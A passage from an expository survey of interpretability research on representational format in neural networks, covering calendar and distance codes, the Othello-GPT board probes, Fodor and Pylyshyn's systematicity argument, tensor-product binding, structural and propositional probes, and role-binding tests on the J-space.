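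The gaps don't represent uncertainty either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one day rather than falling between the two, and moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, a day's activations are widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shift all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues removed this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

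One study concludes that the days are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. It presents the evidence from layer 2 as tentative, because low sensitivity may not mark the activations a model normally produces. Days are also an unusually discrete concept, so colours might give a different result.

On Maley's account, a watch that moves in ticks is still analogue, so having discrete states doesn't by itself determine a representation's format. The format depends on whether later processing depends on the order of the states. The results of Feucht and colleagues suggest that addition in Llama 3.1 8B does not depend on that order, at least at the step where the model computes the sum. For that task, the days are better described as seven symbols whose arrangement comes from the text.

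### Two scales for one distance

A single scale fails most clearly in a model that has to deal with real distances. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, which receives camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm. In its vision-language part, the positions of the gripper and the target object each occupy a three-dimensional subspace. Straight paths in the room remain nearly straight in these subspaces, and distances roughly keep their proportions. The subspaces resemble a map much more closely than anything found in Llama.

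The distance from the gripper to the target is a single number, but the activations have two directions for it, one for near distances and one for far. A probe trained on distances under 15 cm and another trained on distances from 15 to 70 cm had directions with a cosine of 0.04, so they were almost at right angles. Two copies of the same probe, trained on different halves of the data, had a cosine of about 0.2. The method does not create the separation, because the near and far probes had a cosine of over 0.9 on artificial activations with a single direction for distance.

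Erasing the far directions from the activations reduced the far probe's *R*² from 0.84 to almost zero, while the near probe still reached 0.71. Plotting a coarse probe's readings against a fine probe's produces an L shape. As the gripper approaches, the readings move along one arm of the L until about 15 cm, then along the other.

These activations therefore have no single scale for distance. Going from 60 to 50 cm and going from 12 to 2 cm are equal movements in the room, but they shift the activations in unrelated directions. Both codes are analogue, since each varies in an orderly way with distance over its own range. The division suits the task, because the arm needs only a rough distance while it approaches but must be accurate to about a centimetre when it grasps. A researcher who trained one probe on the full range would still have been able to read out the distance, and would have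 had no reason to suspect two codes.

The robot's training also affected the shape that represents its wrist angles. The wrist has a limited range, so its angles lie on an open arc instead of the closed circle that a freely turning joint would give.

### The world or the text

Unlike MolmoBot, which has cameras and an arm, the Llama models have only received text. Their activations may resemble a map of the world only because the text does. Williams considers when such a resemblance would count as representing the world, and sets two further conditions because correspondences are so easy to find.

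The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to use the relations between vehicles, which Shea and Mallory also require. Williams takes an example from work by Jack Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. They extracted the vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. This tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. If the model itself computes this offset from an example in the prompt, as Williams tentatively suggests, then a relation between two activations affects its output. The experiments on days, dates and places have not yet shown such an effect.

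The second condition, success relevance, requires that the system do better at its tasks because its internal structure matches what it is supposed to represent. Karkada and colleagues have shown in detail how word frequencies can have the same structure as the calendar or a map. A model that matches the frequencies will also match the calendar as a side effect, and the match with the frequencies, rather than the match with the calendar, may be enough to explain its success.

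Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but the news has not yet spread. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Whether it has succeeded depends on its task. Williams proposes identifying that task by looking at which outcomes shaped the model's behaviour in training. Similarly, a frog's task is to catch flies because catching flies kept its ancestors alive.

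The first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so predicting a false sentence that people often write is rewarded as much as predicting a true one. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers, partly for whether they are true. After that stage, success can depend on facts about the world, and an internal map could help a model succeed because it matches the world. Gurnee and Tegmark and Gupta and colleagues studied base models, which have been through only the first stage. On Williams's account, the maps in these models are the hardest to distinguish from maps of the text.

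Researchers could test whether a model's map reflects geography or patterns in text by finding places where the two differ. Two towns on opposite sides of a closed border may be 20 kilometres apart and almost never appear in the same article. If a model puts them far apart in activation space and overestimates the distance between them when asked, its map reflects how rarely they are mentioned together. If moving their activations closer together corrected the answer, that would also be direct evidence that some operation in the model uses the distance between activations.

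## The board inside an Othello-playing network

Researchers can't easily tell whether a language model's map reflects geography or text, because nobody can list everything the training text implies about places. Board games are simpler to study because the rules fix the exact position after any list of moves, so researchers know what a network would have to represent and can check it square by square.

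Two people play Othello on an 8 by 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A move can therefore change squares several steps away, but the list of moves doesn't record those changes.

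Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from only about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain these low error rates. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02% on games the network could not have seen.

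They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random legal games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network barely improved the linear probes' accuracy but greatly improved that of the non-linear probes, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form. To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe's output gave a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each move wrongly included or left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with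 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that could never arise in a legal game, where the network could not have learned the legal moves from examples, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. On the same activations, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels and about 75% with the old ones.

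Suppose a black disc stays on D3 for several moves. It is "mine" when Black is about to move, "yours" when White is, then "mine" again. To get its colour from its owner, we also need to know whose turn it is:

| Player to move (*t*) | Owner of the disc (*m*) | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black |
| Black (+1) | Yours (−1) | White |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White |
| White (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black |

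The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign and white when they differ, a relation called an exclusive-or. Suppose the activations have one direction for *m* and another for *t*, and a linear probe classifies the disc as black whenever *am* + *bt* + *k* > 0. The two black rows require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, and adding these gives *k* > 0. The two white rows require −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *k* < 0, which gives *k* < 0. No linear probe can satisfy all four conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or from *m* and *t*.

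This also explains the figure of 75%. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified empty squares perfectly and chose colours at random for the rest would be right about three-quarters of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it and ignores all flips. For black and white, the baseline was right 80% of the time, more often than the linear probe (74%). For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, so that probe must be detecting the effects of flips.

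Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's predictions by adding a probe's direction to the activations. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves. This suggests that the network computes ownership without first computing the colours.

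Encoding each disc as "mine" or "yours" suits Othello because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Chess networks have the same kind of code. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* that linear probes on these networks work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

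The 2022 measurements were sound, but the conclusion that the code is non-linear depended on the assumption that the network represents each piece's colour. The same activations encode ownership linearly. Likewise, a network with separate directions for black and white would have appeared non-linear to anyone probing for "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the property tested isn't linearly readable, and a closely related property may still be.

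### Whether the squares form a picture

The probes find 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. This partly satisfies the Picture Principle, because parts of the activation represent parts of the board, such as D4. But a picture also preserves spatial relations, and the probes could read all 64 squares from an activation that doesn't. If all the directions were at right angles, D4's would be no closer to D5's than to H8's, yet every probe would still work. Pylyshyn made the same objection to treating a table in a computer as a picture. To be pictorial in this fuller sense, the directions would have to be arranged in a way that reflects which squares are neighbours, and later layers would have to use that arrangement.

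Some evidence supports the first condition. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for the squares and joined neighbouring squares with lines, the result looked roughly like the board's grid. However, the same plot for an untrained network looked like a jumbled grid, so part of the pattern doesn't come from training.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured the layout more carefully. Their probe assumes that the network binds squares to states in a way that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each square *s* has a vector **r**<sub>*s*</sub>, each state *c* (mine, yours or empty) has a vector **f**<sub>*c*</sub>, and the board is the matrix

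**B** = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> **r**<sub>*s*</sub> **f**<sub>*y*(*s*)</sub><sup>T</sup>,

where *y*(*s*) is the state of square *s*. To read a square, the probe computes **r**<sub>*s*</sub><sup>T</sup>**B** **f**<sub>*c*</sub> for each state and picks the highest score. If the square vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying **B** by **r**<sub>*s*</sub> cancels every other square and leaves only the state vector for *s*. This is closer to a propositional format than to a picture, since the same three constituents can fill any of 64 roles.

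When the square vectors have 64 dimensions, this probe is another way of writing the ordinary linear probes, so its success shows nothing new. With 52 dimensions, there are too few for each square to have its own. The probe still reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. That comparison may favor the new probe, because it was trained at its reduced size, whereas the linear probes were compressed after training.

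About 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours were true neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. That figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, and to 3% when they trained the probe on boards with randomly assigned states. The positions that tend to occur in games therefore account for only part of the layout.

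Evidence for the second condition is missing. Interventions left almost no errors with either the new probe or the ordinary linear probes, so they can't show which description is right. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network itself uses separate vectors for squares and states.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that the arrangement of the directions doesn't depend on the tokens. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for the same square and state in the two games were unrelated, with a cosine of 0.03. A single rotation of all the directions in a layer raised the cosine to 0.98. The baseline is 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to align even random directions that well. The two sets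 of directions therefore have almost the same arrangement. But the two games also have the same statistics, which could produce the same arrangement whether or not the network uses it, as with the circle of months.

Another experiment combined ordinary Othello with a game in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions from one game could change the network's predictions in the other almost as well as the other game's own directions. The network can therefore reuse a component such as "C3 is mine" under different rules.

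Maze-solving networks may come closer to using neighbour relations. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes earlier work that found, in transformers trained to solve mazes, the maze's connections in the activations at single tokens and "adjacency heads" whose attention follows the maze's layout. If these heads route information by comparing vectors for neighbouring cells, the network uses a spatial relation between vehicles, which nobody has shown for Othello. The format may also vary between networks trained on the same task. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) found that one of their models used a "compositional code", perhaps because it had not fully separated the maze from the positions of tokens in the input.

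### Many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) give a more sceptical account in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found that the network computes the board with many rules that each cover a few squares. One rule is that if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who made that move. This rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the mistake.

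The network also finds legal moves piecemeal. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line ending at G1. For 75.2% of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a single neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost perfectly, counting only neurons devoted to a single move. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well with short rules about squares. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, excluding moves near the centre. The same drop occurred in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the rules describe, but other mechanisms usually keep the move's probability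 from collapsing.

Lin and colleagues think their results suggest that the network has no single compact algorithm, though they can't rule one out. Commenters on their report replied that any algorithm looks like many local checks when it runs in parallel. A program that loops over the board also checks one line at a time, and in a transformer those checks happen at the same time. The architecture also prevents the obvious method of updating the board move by move. To decide which discs flip, the network needs the previous board, but it finishes computing that board only in a late layer, whose output the early layers at the next move can't use. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, the network has to work with partly computed boards.

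The local rules that Singh and colleagues found are compatible with a board code, since they take the states of squares as inputs. But they are evidence against the idea that the network uses the geometry of the square vectors as a map. A neuron that detects a diagonal ending at G1 depends on which squares its weights select, and it would work just as well if all the square directions were at right angles. The network's information about which squares are in line may therefore be mostly in its weights, where no analysis of activation geometry would find it. The rules could still support a pictorial format in the functional sense, because later processing combines squares that lie in a line on the board.

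One could test for a shared spatial rule by removing from the training data every game in which a certain diagonal makes G1 legal, then checking whether the network predicts that G1 is legal when that diagonal appears. It should if it has learned a general rule for diagonals, but not if it has learned a separate rule for each line. Removing the C5 openings did not test this, because the same lines of discs also arise after other openings.

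The network doesn't always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often identifies all the legal moves before the layer where their probes first read the whole board correctly. Changing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network seems to combine that representation with some quicker method.

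The network also gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total reaches 7.1% by move 58. The error rate of 0.01% is lower because it counts only the top prediction. The paper also found that, after a move is made, linear probes can tell whether it was legal and can distinguish between illegal moves onto occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those made out of turn.

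### Different routes to the same board

Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal continuations are then identical. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows differ as they should after sequences that lead to different states.

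Checking only that a model's next move is legal isn't enough to show that it tracks the board. In one version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states, although it has no information about the board.

Li and colleagues' network trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and usually treated two openings that led to the same board differently. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the first still produced nearly perfect games and the second failed immediately. They found the same contrast in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan:

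| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe could read the taxi's location from the first network 91% of the time, but the network rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. It has no single vehicle for the content "at this intersection with this destination", because differences between the routes still affect later processing. Probes can't detect this, since they learn to ignore differences that don't help predict the location.

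*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on Othello makes it easier to learn new tasks about the board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of examples. They scored whether new move lists got the same label when they led to the same board, and different labels when they led to different boards. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and 0.624 respectively, where 1 is perfect. One without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game gave no advantage.

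They suggest that such networks group boards by their legal moves. When they trained networks of another design, called Mamba, to output the board, the boards they produced often contained errors but still had the correct set of legal moves. This fits the finding that Othello-GPT can identify legal moves before the complete board is readable.

However, the random labels are a hard test for a code that represents each square separately. Such a code makes it easy to learn about a single square, such as D4, but a random label for a whole board depends on all 64. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores were better at learning simpler properties, such as whether there are more black or white discs. But even this property depends on colour, which a network that represents ownership must first compute using whose turn it is.

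## Sentence structure and propositions in language models

Sentences depend on constituents and roles even more than the Othello board does, because almost any noun can be the subject or object of almost any verb. A propositional format requires that the same constituents recur in exchanged roles and that later processing respond to those roles. If a model can work out who was treated from "the nurse treats the doctor", the same operation should work for any other sentence of that form.

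### Thoughts made of parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compared two machines that infer *A* from "*A* and *B*". One is a network in which a node labelled "*A* and *B*" excites a node labelled "*A*". It would run the same way without the labels. The other machine writes expressions on a tape, following the rule that it writes "*P*" whenever "*P* and *Q*" appears. On the tape, "*A* and *B*" contains "*A*" as a part, and the same rule turns "*C* and *D*" into "*C*". The network needs a separate connection for that second inference.

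Fodor and Pylyshyn define the symbolic view of the mind by two claims. The first is that complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and that the parts and their arrangement determine what the whole means. The second is that mental processes apply to a representation because of its form. They mean this literally, so some physical relation in the brain must correspond to the relation of part to whole, and that physical structure must cause the behaviour.

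Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English only by memorising a phrase book might understand just one of them, because each phrase is a separate thing to learn. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, anyone who can form one can form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

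They also considered giving the network features that include roles, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This distinguishes it from "Mary loves John", but it fails when the network represents two facts at once. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set contains John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. That is also the set for John hating Sally and Bill loving Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would solve this, but the network would need about as many of them as there are sentences. Systematicity would also remain unexplained, because John-agent would have no more in common with John-patient than with any other feature.

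Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, as it can implement any computer, but they say that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes the resulting challenge as explaining systematicity without merely implementing a symbolic architecture, and notes that it was generally unclear whether the networks proposed since Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique had met this challenge.

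### Roles and fillers as vectors

One of those proposals was the tensor product, which Smolensky set out in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). As in the Othello probe, it multiplies every number in a constituent's vector (the filler) by every number in the vector for its role, then adds the results. Let the fillers be

nurse **n** = (1, 2), doctor **d** = (3, 1),

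and the roles

agent **a** = (0.6, 0.8), patient **p** = (0.8, −0.6).

The nurse as agent gives the matrix **na**<sup>T</sup>, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). The doctor as patient gives **dp**<sup>T</sup>, with rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum represents "the nurse treats the doctor". The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| | Top row | Bottom row | Nouns added without roles |
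| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse treats the doctor | 3, −1 | 2, 1 | (4, 3) |
| The doctor treats the nurse | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 | (4, 3) |

To find the agent, we multiply the matrix by **a**. For the first sentence, this gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for the nurse. Multiplying by **p** gives (3, 1), the vector for the doctor. As with the Othello squares, the other role's contribution cancels out.

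An operation can also use the roles without depending on who fills them. Multiplying either matrix on the right by

*S* = **ap**<sup>T</sup> + **pa**<sup>T</sup>

turns it into the other. The same *S* exchanges agent and patient for every pair of nouns, including nouns that played no part in choosing it. That is the kind of structure-sensitive process that Fodor and Pylyshyn require, and it takes only weighted sums.

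Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the constituents aren't actually present in the matrix, so they can't cause anything. Writing "the nurse treats the doctor" includes writing "nurse", but none of the four numbers in the matrix represents the nurse alone. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's account of format leads to a different conclusion because it disregards the vehicle's physical make-up. If later layers multiply by **a** and **p**, they respond to the constituents, whether or not each constituent has a separate place in the matrix.

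A tensor product shows how a network could have a propositional format, but training may not produce that format. A network could instead learn unrelated vectors for "nurse as agent" and "nurse as patient", the role-marked features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. Researchers could tell the difference by fitting a matrix like *S* to some nouns and testing it on others, where it would fail if the vectors were unrelated.

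### Distances in a parse tree

John Hewitt, one of the researchers behind control tasks, and Christopher Manning looked for grammatical structure in 2019 with a *structural probe*. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "nurses treat doctors", both nouns depend on the verb, so each noun is one link from "treat" and two links from the other noun. The probe learns a matrix *B* such that, for the activation vectors **h**<sub>*i*</sub> and **h**<sub>*j*</sub> of two words in a sentence,

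‖*B*(**h**<sub>*i*</sub> − **h**<sub>*j*</sub>)‖² ≈ number of links between words *i* and *j*.

Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 5) for "nurses", (0, 0, 2) for "treat" and (0, 1, 9) for "doctors". The squared distances are 10 from "nurses" to "treat", 50 from "treat" to "doctors" and 18 from "nurses" to "doctors". These don't match the distances in the tree, but if *B* discards the third coordinate, they become 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree.

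Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit the tree. If plain distances had to be 1, 1 and 2, the verb would lie halfway between the nouns on a straight line. A third word depending on the verb, such as "daily", would also have to be 1 from the verb and 2 from each noun, and no such point exists. With squared distances, each word that depends on the verb can have its own axis.

Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree by joining the words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. The best layers of BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads text in both directions, gave about four-fifths of the correct links. A control network with random weights, which mixes information from neighbouring words but has learned no grammar, gave about three-fifths. Much of the score is therefore available from word identity and nearness, and the evidence for learned syntax is the difference between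 the two scores.

In 2021, Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested how much of that difference comes from meaning. They replaced words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", but kept the grammar. Probes trained on ordinary text scored lower on these sentences for every model, though usually still above the baselines. In the same year, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy tested whether models use the distances. They took sentences with two possible parses and changed the activations until the probe gave one parse or the other. In some BERT-based models, the predictions shifted to fit the new parse, so distances of this kind can affect the output.

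But tree distances don't show who treats whom. In both "nurses treat doctors" and "doctors treat nurses", each noun is one link from the verb and two from the other noun. Hewitt and Manning's second probe, which measures each word's depth in the tree, also gives the same values for both sentences. The structural probe therefore finds which words are grammatically linked, but not who does what to whom, which a proposition must also specify.

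### Names, countries and binding

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for representations of facts rather than grammar. They trained probes on models reading descriptions of small worlds, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest", to tell whether a statement like *contains(chest, key)* was true. The probes largely succeeded, and changing the activations changed the generated text in predictable ways. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that such a probe treats each proposition as a unit. It needs separate training for each one and doesn't use the fact that *contains(chest, key)* and *contains(chest, coin)* have parts in common.

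In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a mechanism by which language models combine the parts of a proposition. Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Japan." The activation at "Greg" is roughly a vector for the name plus a *binding identifier*, and the activation at "Italy" is a vector for the country plus a matching identifier. Laura and Japan have a different matching pair. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the identifiers of the two names, the model answered as though Greg lived in Japan.

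Simple addition is enough here because Greg and Italy are at different tokens. It fails only when several constituents have to share one vector. The particular identifiers don't matter, only which items have the same one.

Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt built *propositional probes* in 2024. As Chalmers describes them, one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a binding probe checks which name and country have similar values in a "binding subspace". Together they output a list of propositions such as *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. The probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations, although they were trained on simple English templates. In some cases the list was right when the model's answer was wrong, for instance when a prompt injection (a planted instruction) misled the model.

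Names and countries are an easy case because the kinds of word determine the roles, so nobody can mistake *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)* for *LivesIn(Italy, Greg)*. But if the nurse and the doctor shared an identifier, a probe could detect that they belonged to the same event but not who treated whom.

### A grid of entities and relations

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which each person or object has several attributes. In one text, Sean hails from Phoenix and resides in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the entities and relations in the order they were introduced, so Phoenix has the address [1, 1], Perm [1, 2], Austin [2, 1] and Berlin [2, 2].

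Dai and colleagues recorded the activation at each attribute in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Using a form of regression, they found the directions along which the activations varied most closely with the two indices. A handful of these directions predicted both indices almost perfectly. When they plotted the activations on the first two directions, the points formed a grid with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3 8B gave similar results.

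The plot alone doesn't show that the model has a grid. As with the one-hot code, a regression fitted to the indices could put unrelated symbols in order.

Interventions provide better evidence. Dai and colleagues asked questions in the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model must infer the relation from the example. They then moved the activation at "Berlin" to points across the plane. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest within the cell for [2, 2] and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Large shifts within the plane made the model much less accurate, whereas shifts in random directions had little or no effect.

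Dai and colleagues could also change which cell the model looked up. Shifting the relation index at "Perm" in the question raised the score of the attribute in the next column and lowered the original answer's score. They infer that the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the name, combines them into an address at the last token, and uses that address to find the attribute.

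The relation index reflects more than a word's place in the sentence. A probe trained on texts with the second and third entities' attributes in shuffled order still predicted the indices in the original texts well (*R*² of about 0.8), and vice versa. Attributes bound to relations with similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", also had similar positions.

The grid varies with the topic, so a probe trained on texts about cities, for example, might do poorly on texts about occupations. Adding a correction vector improved the predictions, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the grids share a structure. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, using its known position in the grid. This moves every cell's average to the right place whatever the original arrangement, so the improvement is weak evidence of a common structure.

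One could describe the grid as a set of propositions, a table or a map, but it is least like a map. Closeness on a map represents something, whereas entities 1 and 2 are neighbours only because the text introduced them one after the other. The similarity of related columns is more map-like, but no experiment has shown that the model uses it. The steering results also don't show that equal steps mean the same thing everywhere in the grid, because Dai and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each step.

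A table is the best description for the question tested, because the model finds a row and a column and reads the cell. A table can carry the same content as a list of propositions, since the cell with "Berlin" amounts to *LivesIn(Jose, Berlin)*. It also avoids the problem with role-marked features, because it ties "Berlin" to one person and one relation together. Tables and lists of propositions differ in which operations they make easy. A table makes it easy to look up one fact but has no obvious place for "Sean thinks that Jose lives in Berlin", where one proposition is part of another.

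Models also haven't been tested on sentences in which the same entity changes roles. In "the nurse treats the doctor, and the doctor treats the lawyer", the doctor is an attribute in one cell and the entity for another row. A propositional format would use the same constituent both times. Dai and colleagues say they didn't examine how a model assigns an index when an entity becomes an attribute.

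### Who treated whom

The most direct test with reversible roles concerns directions that stand for words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

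*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂**h**<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying by *W<sub>U</sub>*, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, gives a direction in layer ℓ for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "doctor" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "doctor" at some point. The *J-space* consists of all weighted sums of a few of these directions, with no negative weights. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the strongest directions included those for "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

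A list of active words doesn't show who does what to whom. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would give the same list. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space nevertheless encodes these roles. They used sets of four sentences in which a noun's role varies independently of its position. After each sentence, they asked "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

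| | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.994 | 0.0002 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.995 | 0.0002 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.267 | 0.726 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.085 | 0.909 |

The model gets all four right, although it is less certain when the doctor is the patient.

The main experiments used the noun pairs doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to read a noun's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. They probed the full residual stream, the part of it in the J-space (using up to 16 word directions), the remainder, and a random subspace of the same rank.

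| | Full residual stream | Everything outside the J-space | Random subspace | J-space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Probes can read the roles almost perfectly from the full activation, where guessing would score 0.5, and removing the J-space part barely changes their accuracy. In every model, probes read the roles slightly better from a random slice of the activation than from a J-space part of the same size. Non-linear probes, which could in principle read products of roles and fillers, didn't reverse that order.

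These probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns, so their high scores don't show that a role is represented the same way for all nouns. When Dawlah and colleagues left one pair out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full residual stream. They attribute the drop to the set-up, because every source of activations fell below chance. At the noun's own token, accuracy for the left-out pair was between 0.594 and 0.644, compared with 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space.

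We would expect such weak transfer if the models had separate features for "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent", but it is also compatible with tensor products. In a tensor product, changing a noun **x** from agent to patient moves the activation by **x**(**p** − **a**)<sup>T</sup>, which depends on the noun. A linear probe trained on some nouns will then work on others only if all the nouns have something in common. A probe trained on just two pairs can also succeed in many ways without learning a general role. The test with a matrix that exchanges roles would be more informative.

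Dawlah and colleagues also steered the models along a direction fitted to change the answer. In Gemma-3-12B, steering raised or lowered the noun's log-odds of being the answer by almost one unit. If the direction affected binding, steering should also have changed how strongly the answer depended on the noun's role in the sentence. It did so no more than steering along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. However, the method failed a check in all three models, because swapping the word directions for two nouns barely changed the answers. The intervention may have been too weak to affect binding.

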